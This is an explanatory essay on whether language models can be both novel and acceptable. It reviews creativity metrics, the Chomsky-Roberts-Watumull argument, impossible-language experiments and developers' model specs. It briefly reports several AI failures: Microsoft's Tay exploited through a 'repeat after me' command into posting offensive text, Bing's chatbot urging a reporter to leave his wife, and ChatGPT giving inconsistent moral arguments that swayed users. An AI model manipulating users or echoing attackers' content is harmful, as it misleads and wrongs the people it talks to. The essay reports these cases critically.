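# Can a generative model be both novel and acceptable, and does preference training make it so?

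## What do novelty and acceptability mean for a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, music or code after training on many existing examples. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People generally want a model's output to be new, since an existing text is easier to look up. They also want it to be acceptable, which means well made, true where truth matters, and within the norms of its readers. These goals can conflict, and in March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors argued that machine learning systems cannot balance them. Whether they are right depends partly on what "new" and "acceptable" mean, and researchers have used both words in several senses.

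### How a model produces an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025) express the probability of a whole text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 therefore has a probability of 0.01.

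To write an answer, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This process, called sampling, is why the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. At 1 the program uses them unchanged, while lower values favour the likeliest tokens and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) sampled at 1 in *NoveltyBench*, a test of how many different answers models give. They regarded this as the best case for variety, because most commercial services default to settings that produce less varied answers.

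Developers usually train a language model in stages. They first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any document, but nothing in its training singles out helpful answers, so it may follow a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers. They then use preference training, which relies on judgements about which of two or more outputs is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those judgements to train a reward model that scores new outputs, then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning to produce outputs that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model on the judgements directly, without a separate reward model. All the training after the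 base model is called post-training.

Some developers publish a model at each stage of training, which lets outsiders compare them. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with versions of it trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and did the same for three other base models. Most of what we know about how preference training affects variety comes from comparisons like this.

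### What counts as new

Psychologists ask a related question, which is what makes a product creative. Their standard definition, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger reviewed in 2012, requires originality and effectiveness. Psychologists' other wordings for effectiveness include "useful", "fit" and "appropriate to the task at hand", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). The definition requires effectiveness because a meaningless string of letters can be original without being creative.

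The thought is an old one. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement*, made originality the first property of genius, but added that there can be "original nonsense", so that the products of genius must also be exemplary, fit to serve others as a standard. He also had a view on what to do when the two conflict. Taste, he wrote, clips the wings of genius, and if one of them has to give way it should be genius. (Philosophers usually read the passage as an early form of the standard definition, though Alison Hills and Alexander Bird dispute this.)

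Whether an idea is new depends on what it is compared with. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, published in Interalia Magazine, the philosopher Margaret Boden separates psychological creativity, where the idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where nobody has had it before. She illustrates the difference with a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but it would be odd to deny that the girl was being creative.

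For a model, the closest equivalent to "new to its maker" is "absent from its training data", and that data may well include many copies of *Macbeth*. Novelty is then how far an output departs from a stated reference set, which might be the training data, the model's own usual answers, or everything people have ever made. Nobody has a record of everything people have made, so researchers use a large sample of text from the internet instead.

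The choice of reference set can change the finding. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured originality as the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) in an output that do not occur in the model's training data, which required models with public training data. In the one pair they could compare, the post-trained model was more original than its base model, whereas Lu and colleagues had earlier found that originality falls with RLHF. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the reference set may account for the disagreement, since Lu and colleagues had compared outputs with a large corpus of internet text. One pair of models is too few to confirm this, but it is a good reason to check what the outputs were compared with in any claim about novelty. Padmakumar and colleagues reserve the word "novelty" for a different quantity, a score that averages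 originality with quality.

Diversity is how much a model's outputs to the same prompt differ. It is separate from novelty, because a model could give everyone the same joke that no human ever told, or answer the same prompt with a different famous quotation each time. The goal in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), a study of open-ended puzzles for language models, is for outputs to be coherent, as varied as possible, and not regurgitated from training data.

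Boden treats surprise as a third condition of creativity, beside newness and value. It is usually measured by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the output, so unlikely outputs score high. Every long text is improbable because its probability is a product of many numbers below one, so Franceschelli and Musolesi average over tokens. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring short literary texts in Persian, uses perplexity, which is closely related to this average, as a stand-in for originality in the language at large. Perplexity is an imperfect stand-in because a line that occurs once in the training data can be improbable under the model without being novel, and a sentence that nobody has written before can have predictable content.

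Randomness is a property of the procedure that produces the output. It is one crude way of getting the other three. Shypula and colleagues note that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless. Padmakumar and colleagues tested OLMo-7B, an open base model, on stories, lines of poetry and puzzles about the inventive use of tools, at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0. Originality rose with temperature throughout that range. The combined score of originality and quality rose at first and then dropped, because past some point, which differed by task, quality fell faster than originality rose.

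### What counts as acceptable

Acceptability is whether an output meets the standards that people set for it, and it has at least three parts. Quality is how well made the output is for its purpose. Truth is whether its claims are correct, which hardly matters for a riddle or a fable. Norms are the moral and social limits on what anyone should produce. An output can easily meet some of these standards and fail another. A fluent biography with invented prizes has quality but fails on truth. Accurate directions for poisoning a reservoir fail only on norms, and a clumsy but correct proof fails only on quality.

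The "effectiveness" in the standard definition of creativity covers quality and sometimes truth, but it does not obviously cover norms. Philosophers have argued over this gap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions creative accounting that cheats investors, creative testimony that misleads jurors, and creative torture. Paisley Livingston argues that a creative product has to be effective only as a means to its intended end, whatever that end is. Berys Gaut argues that it has to be good of its kind, and that a method of torture can be good of its kind without being good. Hills and Bird go further and deny that it has to be good in any way. On all three views, a model could produce something creative that no company would want to publish, so a test of creativity is not also a test of acceptability.

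Other philosophers hold that only an agent can create, so a snowflake is not creative even if it is beautiful and unique. On this view, a model might never be creative, whatever it wrote. But novelty and acceptability are properties of the output, so we can study them without settling that dispute.

In practice, researchers choose narrow standards that they can check. Shypula and colleagues count a program as valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input, even if no one would have a use for it. Padmakumar and colleagues score stories on how well they develop the given characters and plot, on coherence and logical progression, and on grammar, but like Shypula and colleagues, they don't consider norms.

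Standards of acceptability also change. Boden distinguishes exploring a style within its rules from transforming it by dropping a rule. Her example of transformation is Schoenberg, who made atonal music by giving up the rule that a piece begins and ends in the same key, so his music was wrong by that rule. A judge who applies the old standard will reject some of the most novel work, but will be right to reject most other work that breaks the rules, because breaking a rule rarely produces anything valuable.

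Finally, one acceptable output is much easier to get than a reliable supply. If 99 per cent of a model's answers are acceptable and failures are independent, the chance that 100 answers are all acceptable is about 37 per cent. That model might be too unreliable for a bank that lets it write to customers unsupervised, while a novelist who throws away nine suggestions in ten could use a far worse one.

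### Ten answers to one prompt

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for a use for an old bicycle wheel. Eight of the answers are to hang it from the kitchen ceiling as a rack for pans, each worded differently. One is to stand it in the garden for beans to climb. One is to boil it, which serves no purpose. Nine of the ten answers are good, but the ten contain only three distinct ideas, two of which are good.

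This is model A. Model B gives the pan rack all ten times, worded differently each time. Model C gives the pan rack once and a different nonsensical answer each of the other nine times.

| Model | Good answers | Distinct answers | Distinct and good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Each column has a different winner. B suits someone who wants a safe answer every time, and A suits someone who wants ideas. C wins only on a measure that leaves out whether the answers make sense. None of the columns measures novelty. If pan racks and bean frames are common on the web, no good answer in the table is new.

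Published measures combine the columns in different ways. Shypula and colleagues propose "effective semantic diversity", which in its simplest form divides the number of distinct valid answers by the number of all answers. A scores 0.2, and B and C score 0.1 each. Because this ratio depends on the number of samples, they also compare answers in pairs. In the version they define for programs, a pair counts as different if both answers are valid and differ in meaning, or if only one is valid. Of the 45 pairs that A's ten answers make, 17 count as different, 9 of them because one member is the boiled wheel.

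Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. A repeated answer scores zero, and each answer has 0.8 times the weight of the one before it. Ten distinct, excellent answers would score 10 overall. If each good idea about the wheel gets 10 and the nonsense gets 1, the lowest mark on their scale, model A scores about 4.1 when the bean frame comes second and 2.6 when it comes ninth, with the nonsense last in both cases. Model B scores 2.2.

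The rankings of real models change in the same way. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers per prompt from 20 models, all since superseded. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, gave the most distinct answers, an average of 6.74 out of ten, but came fifteenth on the combined score, with 2.81. Google's Gemma-2-2B averaged 5.66 distinct answers and came first on the combined score, with 4.63.

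### How researchers measure each quantity

A common automatic measure of diversity is the distance between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) averages this distance over all pairs of texts. It warns that noisy or irrelevant text also scores high, so texts should first pass a basic quality check. Shypula and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared three related models at writing programs. The base version of Llama 3.1 looked the most diverse by embedding distance, although an extremely low proportion of its programs were valid.

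Counting distinct answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names for the characters is a repeat. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It matched their labels on 79 per cent of the remaining 100. The classifier is accurate enough for averages over many prompts, but it gets about one comparison in five wrong.

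Researchers mostly rely on other models to judge quality. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer with a reward model, converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 10, and calibrated them against ratings by GPT-4. Padmakumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o for marks from 1 to 5, and compared model-given marks with human ones. The two were loosely related, with correlations of 0.61 for poetry, 0.53 for stories and 0.62 for the tool puzzles, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

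Human ratings are the usual way to measure all of these, but they are expensive and can miss a lack of novelty. Padmakumar and colleagues give the example of a novice judge who rates a poem highly without knowing that the model copied it word for word from its training data.

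## What is the argument that a model cannot have both?

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) made the best-known argument that a model cannot be both novel and acceptable in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT's release. They wrote that systems like ChatGPT are "constitutionally unable to balance creativity with constraint". Roberts, like Chomsky, is a linguist, and Watumull directs artificial intelligence work at a technology company. Chomsky said in an interview two months later that he and Roberts were consultants who agreed with the article, and that Watumull wrote it (Chomsky and Polychroniou, 2023, *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For*).

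The article is short and leaves some steps unstated. In full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To be useful, a model must produce output that at least looks new.
2. To be acceptable to most users, it must avoid morally objectionable content.
3. Doing both takes an ability to tell the possible from the impossible, and an ability to reason from moral principles.
4. Programs that learn statistical patterns from data have neither ability.
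5. Their developers can therefore only restrict them crudely, from outside.

Chomsky and colleagues conclude that these models will either overgenerate, producing falsehoods and endorsing unethical decisions along with true and ethical ones, or undergenerate, taking no position on anything. They cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages in 2016, as an example of overgeneration, and ChatGPT's noncommittal answers about the ethics of terraforming Mars as an example of undergeneration.

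### Where the two verbs come from

The verbs "overgenerate" and "undergenerate" come from generative linguistics, the school that Chomsky founded. A generative grammar is a set of explicit rules that determines which strings of words are sentences of a language. A grammar overgenerates if it allows strings that speakers reject, and undergenerates if it excludes strings that speakers accept.

In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, the linguist Tim Hunter (2024) goes through a standard example, the rule for forming questions in English. The correct rule refers to the structure of the sentence. It moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause to the front, wherever that verb falls. A rule that instead moves the third word to the front correctly turns "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" But it turns "The dog in the corner will bark"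 into "In the dog the corner will bark?", which no speaker accepts, and it never produces "Will the dog in the corner bark?", which every speaker accepts. So the rule overgenerates and undergenerates at once. Changing the number doesn't help, because moving the sixth word gives the right question for the longer sentence, but the shorter one has only four words.

The argument about language models has the same form. If a model lacks the principles that separate good outputs from bad ones, making its outputs bolder or more cautious only trades one failure for the other.

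The analogy is imperfect because English speakers agree about nearly all of these strings, whereas users often disagree about whether an answer to a moral question is acceptable. So there may be no single set of outputs that a model ought to produce.

### How people are supposed to manage it

Chomsky holds that people achieve both novelty and appropriateness whenever they talk, so he does not think the two conflict in general. In *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), he called this the creative aspect of language use. Ordinary speech is unbounded, since speakers constantly produce sentences they have never met before. It is free of stimulus control, since nothing in a speaker's surroundings or inner state fixes what she will say. It is also appropriate, since listeners recognise it as fitting the situation. Chomsky traced the idea to Descartes, who thought that someone might build a machine that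 spoke when touched, but not one that could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it.

A language model is unbounded in this sense, since sampling can produce an endless supply of new texts. It is harder to say that it is free of stimulus control, because the prompt fixes the probabilities and a random draw selects the text, and Chomsky would not count either as freedom. But how a text was produced doesn't settle whether it is new or whether it fits.

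Chomsky's account also leaves open how people balance novelty with appropriateness. He told Polychroniou that the production of speech involves properties as mysterious to us as they were to Galileo. This is a problem for premise 3, because if nobody knows how people do it, it is hard to be confident that a machine would have to do it by reasoning from principles.

### Could a ranking do the work of principles?

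Premises 1 and 2 are fairly safe. The argument only requires that novelty matter for some uses of a model, even though many others, such as translating a form, need little of it. Chomsky and colleagues themselves grant that the programs can help with computer programming and with rhymes for light verse. Premise 2 mentions only moral content, but the conclusion also covers falsehoods, so premise 2 needs to be widened to include truth.

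Premise 3 is much less secure. A system that had learned to rank new outputs from better to worse could discard everything below some cut-off, even without a principle that explained the order. A reward model is an attempt to build such a ranking.

Language models already roughly rank sentences by grammar. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, points out that they have no concept of a well-formed sentence. Researchers instead check whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" should get a higher probability than the same sentence with "is".

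In 1957 Chomsky claimed that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, because nobody had ever said either. Most language models give the original sentence a higher probability. Hao thinks this result doesn't address Chomsky's broader point that a learner needs some way to generalise beyond the sentences it has seen. Every language model has a way to do this, so on Hao's reading the two sides largely agree.

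A ranking can therefore sort sentences that are new to the model, but whether it sorts them well enough depends on its mistakes. Suppose a model has ten candidate answers, six of them acceptable, and ranks those six at the top. A cut-off after the sixth keeps all the good answers and excludes all the bad ones. If one of the bad answers comes third instead, a cut-off after the second answer excludes it but loses four good ones, and a cut-off after the seventh keeps all the good ones but lets the bad one through. No cut-off avoids both failures, which is the predicament that Chomsky and colleagues describe. A single mistake in the ranking is enough to cause it, so principles would help only if they led to fewer mistakes.

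A ranking learned from examples may become unreliable when an output is very different from those examples, whereas someone who has a principle can apply it to a case unlike any she has seen. The ranking would then be least reliable for the most novel outputs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, a reply to the article's critics, gives an example from arithmetic. A model called Minerva seemed to have mastered sums with two-digit numbers but failed altogether at multiplying four-digit ones. Marcus inferred that it was matching patterns in stored examples and had not learned what multiplication is. Minerva is long out of date, but the worry applies to any learned ranking, and only testing can show how serious it is in a given case. Premise 3 is too strong as it stands.

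### The experiments on impossible languages

Chomsky and colleagues support premise 4 mainly with a claim about language. They hold that people are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. They say that machine learning programs have no such limits and learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is one that no child could acquire in the normal way. Linguists widely agree that a language whose rules depended on counting words would be impossible.

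In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim. They altered English text to make several impossible languages and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on them. In the language called WordHop, verbs lose their endings, and a marker for singular or plural appears four words after the verb. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". In a control language, NoHop, the marker comes straight after the verb: "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". GPT-2 learned WordHop less well than NoHop, and Kallini and colleagues concluded that the models do not learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

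Hunter objects that comparing NoHop with WordHop is the wrong test. Human languages have many rules that connect distant words through sentence structure, and none that connect them by counting. To test whether a model also learns structural rules more easily, one has to compare a structural rule with a counting rule when both connect distant words. NoHop puts the marker right next to the verb, so GPT-2 may have found WordHop harder only because the marker was further away.

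Hunter suggests that a better control would be a language that puts the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is. In "He clean the bookshelf with glee", the marker would come after "bookshelf", whereas WordHop puts it after "glee". Hunter admits that such a language would be hard to produce automatically, because someone has to decide the structure of every sentence.

Studies in 2025 mostly failed to find a clean separation:

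- In *Anything Goes?* (2025), researchers trained models on several real languages and on impossible ones. The models did not learn all the real languages better than all the impossible ones.
- In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), researchers compared real languages with altered versions of themselves. They found no stable boundary, and the models often did better on the impossible version.
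- *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), a review, concludes that the impossible languages that models find hard are simply more complex or more random. The hardest of all consisted of randomly shuffled words, which left no structure to learn.

In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) responded to the New York Times article. They trained GPT-2 small on ordinary English, on English with every sentence reversed, and on English in which the position of a negation depends on whether the number of words is odd or even. They used both simple generated sentences and a standard collection of text called BabyLM.

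The model learned ordinary English most easily. On reversed English its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text, was up to 2.25 times as high. The odd-even rule made learning clearly harder on the simple sentences but made almost no difference on BabyLM. LSTMs, an older kind of network, showed little difference between the three languages.

Reversing sentences is a useful test because it neither adds nor removes information. A perfect predictor would do equally well in both directions, so extra randomness cannot explain the gap between them. But Wang and Ma trained only one model in each condition, which they warn rules out any formal statistical conclusion. At most, the experiments so far suggest that "equal facility" is false for some models and some impossible languages, and roughly true for others.

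The contrast with people needs qualifying too. Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023), in *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, agree that people can master both kinds of rule, but say that the brain handles them differently. On their account, learning a real foreign language activates Broca's area, a region associated with language, while learning an impossible rule activates only areas that people use for general problem-solving. The brain-imaging experiment they cite used real and impossible versions of Italian. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), by co-authors of Kallini's, adds that the volunteers learned both versions at similar rates and to similar levels of accuracy. So learning scores alone may not show whether a learner treats the two kinds of rule differently. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and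 impossible language* (2025) also points out that linguists still have no solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar.

Even if models did learn impossible languages just as easily, premise 4 would not follow, because a learner that could have acquired any rule may still have acquired a particular one. A model trained on English gives reversed English a very low probability, even if it would have learned reversed English from different training. Chomsky and colleagues also object that these systems can learn that the earth is flat, but people can learn that too if everyone around them says so. None of these experiments tested moral reasoning, which is the other half of the premise.

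### Was the restraint a choice?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied within days in a blog post, *The False Promise of Chomskyism*. He describes ChatGPT's refusal to take sides as "a choice, imposed by OpenAI using reinforcement learning". He says that ChatGPT is a consumer product, and that the people who condemned it for neutrality would have condemned it much more loudly for taking controversial stands.

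Aaronson was working for OpenAI at the time, on a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to study the theory of AI safety. He added a note disclosing this after a commenter told him he should. According to the note, no one at OpenAI asked him to write the post or saw it beforehand.

Aaronson is right that a model's neutral answers are poor evidence that it can't take a stand when a company has trained it to avoid taking sides. But Chomsky and colleagues had already said that programmers imposed the restriction, and claimed that the programmers had nothing better available. Refuting that claim would require a model that takes stands on controversial questions and can defend them well, and Aaronson doesn't offer one.

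The words "from outside" in premise 5 are more doubtful. Reinforcement learning changes the numbers inside the model that determine its probabilities, so the restraint becomes part of the model. Developers choose what to train for, but parents and teachers make similar choices for children, and we don't usually conclude that the children's restraint is external. Whether the restriction has to be crude is a separate question that depends on how much acceptable output is lost along with the objectionable output, which researchers can measure.

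### Capacities and outputs

Some defenders of the article think that replies like Aaronson's miss the point. A commenter named Michael wrote under the post that the article's complaints are about the system's capacities, not the properties of its output. On this view, ChatGPT can produce text that seems true or moral, but it cannot determine whether a claim is true or care about anything. Aaronson answered that, by that reasoning, language models only seem to write working code for millions of programmers. Michael replied that appearances can fail when someone depends on them, and gave the example of Bugs Bunny, who seems to be a funny rabbit until you try to cook the tape.

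Marcus makes a related point with the example of a broken clock, which is right twice a day without keeping track of time. Almost any correct behaviour can have several possible causes, so psychologists try to identify the actual one by looking at errors and at how well the behaviour carries over to new cases.

He also concedes that he found the article overwritten and too reliant on anecdotes, with little reference to empirical research and not much that was new. He says that single examples are weak evidence for either side because ChatGPT's answers vary so much from one attempt to the next. He argues that these systems are useful but far from true intelligence, and even further from offering any insight into the human mind. One could accept all of that and still think that a model can produce work that is both new and acceptable.

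Chomsky's own answers to critics were also mostly about what models can explain. In an interview that April (Chomsky and Mirfakhraie 2023, *ChatGPT and human intelligence*), he said that language models cannot help explain how people acquire language, because they do "just as well" with languages that people cannot acquire. In May he told Polychroniou that the limit is in the design, so no future innovation in this kind of AI could overcome it. In an email that Marcus published, he added that better performance would only make the flaw clearer, since the models would also get better at these impossible languages.

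In the May interview, though, Chomsky separated competence, the knowledge a system has, from performance, which is what it does. He thought it quite possible that future engineering projects would match or surpass human performance, as calculators did long ago, though he did not say that those projects would be language models. The limit he attributed to language models was one of competence, but whether outputs are both novel and acceptable is a question about performance. His position in May therefore supports the article's conclusion much less than the article's wording suggests. He still expected the lack of a moral faculty to have practical effects, and gave the example of automated patient care, where errors that human judgement would have overcome could lead to "a horror story".

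### What would count against the argument?

The claim that no model can produce outputs that are both novel and acceptable is the easiest version of the argument to refute, since one model that did so reliably would be enough. A fair test would state what the outputs were compared with to judge their novelty, include controversial prompts, use judges who did not know which outputs came from a model, and count the acceptable requests that the model refused. Failures by particular models, however many, cannot establish the claim, because the next model may do better. Establishing it would take a proof that applied to models as people actually build and use them.

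The claim that models lack the capacity for moral reasoning is consistent with their giving good answers to familiar questions. Better evidence against it would be judgements that stayed the same when irrelevant details changed, and that remained sensible in cases unlike anything in the training data. Evidence from inside a model that it represents a principle and relies on it would also count. If a defender of the claim would accept none of this evidence, it is unclear what the claim predicts.

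To test the claim about impossible languages, experiments should look for a consistent advantage for rules based on structure over rules based on counting. The rules would have to be equally complex and span equal distances, and the advantage would have to appear in several languages and over repeated training runs. No experiment so far has met that standard.

Premise 5 would be false if developers could train a model to produce much less objectionable content with little loss of acceptable novelty. The most direct evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after preference training.

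## Do the examples show what they were cited for?

Chomsky and colleagues gave three concrete examples of what goes wrong with language models. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had posted offensive tweets, and ChatGPT had refused to take a side on terraforming Mars. The third example was a prediction that a model might misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". All three are weaker evidence than they seem in the article, for different reasons.

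### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that wrote in the style of a nineteen-year-old girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Microsoft built it from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. It also had prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police chokehold. Within hours Tay was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

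Chomsky and colleagues say that trolls had filled Tay with offensive training data. But in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, blamed some users for a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability Microsoft had overlooked. He did not name the vulnerability, but it was most likely the "repeat after me" command, which made Tay post whatever the user wrote next. The Verge reported at the time that many of the nastiest tweets came from Tay simply copying users.

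Copying doesn't account for all of Tay's offensive tweets. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also describes Tay as parroting its users at first and later generating offensive tweets of its own. Microsoft didn't say how many of the tweets were copied.

That figure would matter because an echoed tweet has no novelty, since the user wrote it a moment earlier. It breaks social norms, but it doesn't show whether novelty and acceptability conflict, and Microsoft could have prevented it by removing one command. The answer about the Holocaust is better evidence for the article because the program produced it itself, without any check on whether it was true or decent. New America points out that Tay could identify "Holocaust" as a noun and connect it with other words, but had none of the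 historical knowledge that would make a person hesitate.

The chatbot Tay dates from 2016. Researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and began training language models on human preferences after that. Tay had filters and canned answers but no preference training, so its failure can't show whether preference training works.

The experience of Microsoft's earlier chatbot XiaoIce suggests that Tay's failure depended on who was talking to it as well as on how it worked. XiaoIce had about 40 million users in China, and Microsoft described it as a great success. New America notes that speech is more restricted there, so the comparison doesn't show that XiaoIce was the better program.

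### The conversation about Mars

Watumull asked ChatGPT five questions. He first asked whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, which means changing the planet so that it can support human life. ChatGPT called the topic complex and controversial, gave an argument on each side, and concluded that the answer depends on one's perspective. Watumull then asked for ChatGPT's own perspective. It replied that an AI has none and gave more considerations for and against. One was the value of preserving ecosystems that have existed for millions of years, which is an odd consideration because nobody has found an ecosystem on Mars.

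He next asked why an AI could not have a perspective. ChatGPT answered that it was a model trained on text, with no consciousness, feelings or experiences. His fourth question was whether a person may morally ask an amoral AI for help with moral decisions. ChatGPT gave almost the same reply as it had to the first question, calling the topic "complex" and concluding that the answer depends on one's perspective. Finally he asked whether ChatGPT's moral indifference was itself immoral. ChatGPT replied that a system without moral beliefs is neither moral nor immoral, and that the people who design, train and use it are responsible for keeping it in line with their principles. Chomsky and colleagues compared this to the defence of just following orders.

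There are at least three possible explanations for these replies:

- **Inability.** The model could not have produced a committed answer, whatever anyone asked.
- **Instruction.** The developer had placed a request for neutrality in the system prompt, which is text that a model receives before the user's first message.
- **Trained habit.** Training had made neutral answers much more probable, so they would appear even with no instruction present.

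We can't tell the three explanations apart from the transcript, because they all predict the same words. ChatGPT's descriptions of itself don't help either, because training shapes them as much as any other output.

Other evidence suggests that the neutrality was a trained habit. On 16 February 2023, three weeks before the article appeared, OpenAI published part of the guidelines it gave the people who reviewed ChatGPT's outputs for training. Under these guidelines, the model should offer to describe the viewpoints of various people and movements on a controversial topic, and should not take a side. ChatGPT answered Watumull's first question in almost exactly this way. The guidelines support Aaronson's view that the neutrality was OpenAI's choice, and they are better evidence for it than his word, since he was working for the company.

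Inability to commit fits the evidence poorly. *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'* (Bove, 2023) reports that in the same month, Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. That chatbot, which Microsoft had built on a model from OpenAI, did not lack commitment.

ChatGPT also took sides on some moral questions. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these arguments and asked them to judge a dilemma of this kind. The participants' judgements shifted towards the argument they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and 80 per cent believed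 it had not influenced them.

So the article was wrong that ChatGPT refused to take a stand on anything. But the study doesn't help the article's critics much, because ChatGPT defended both answers to the same question, varying at random from one response to the next. That comes close to what Chomsky and colleagues meant by endorsing ethical and unethical decisions alike.

### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

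In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would do the talking. Without "Bill", the sentence means that others can't talk to John. Chomsky and colleagues thought that a model might miss this change, because it might interpret the shorter sentence by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate". John does the eating in both, and the second leaves out what he ate. "John is too stubborn to talk to" would then mean that John won't talk to someone or other.

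They wrote that programs "may well" make this mistake but did not report testing this. Aaronson tested it and found that ChatGPT seemed to work out from the context whether the words were a complete sentence or a fragment, much as he would himself. A user in a MetaFilter thread, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), asked ChatGPT what the phrase meant. It correctly answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions.

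These two informal attempts show that the error was not inevitable, but they can't show that ChatGPT had learned the rule. Chomsky had used the sentence in his work since the 1980s, so the training data probably contained explanations of it. ChatGPT could also have guessed the meaning from the word "stubborn", since stubborn people are hard to talk to.

A harder test would use new sentences in which common sense suggests the wrong reading. In "The nurse is too busy to sing to", someone else would do the singing, but a reader who ignored the final "to" would assume the nurse would. A model that answered correctly on hundreds of sentences like this, and on matching ones without the final "to", would have learned something that works like the rule, even if, like most English speakers, it couldn't explain it.

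### What developers now tell their models

ChatGPT's answers about Mars reflected the policy of early 2023. OpenAI now publishes its policy in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the 2025 edition, the section "Assume an objective point of view" tells models to give relevant context and a range of perspectives on contested moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, without taking a stance. On clear cases, such as slavery and genocide, it tells them to say outright that these are wrong.

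The neutrality is a default. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the section as a user-level rule, so a user can override it. Another rule on the list is that models should present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum, so someone who asked for the strongest case for terraforming Mars should get it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, ChatGPT can help a user start a tobacco company without raising ethical questions that the user didn't ask about, but it should not help anyone forge a doctor's signature.

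OpenAI last announced changes to the document on 18 August 2026. The changes it describes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about a model's limits, and none concerns contested moral questions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). It asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and, like most professionals who deal with the public, generally not to volunteer political opinions. But it also treats a deliberately vague answer, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that with this document Anthropic moved away from a simple list of rules towards teaching the model how to think.

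That change is relevant to the claim that developers can only restrict a model crudely, because a developer who trains a model on reasons is at least attempting something less crude. But we can't tell from the document whether the model then reasons from them.

These are also only statements of what the companies want. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's document as a "north star" that the company keeps adjusting its systems towards. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

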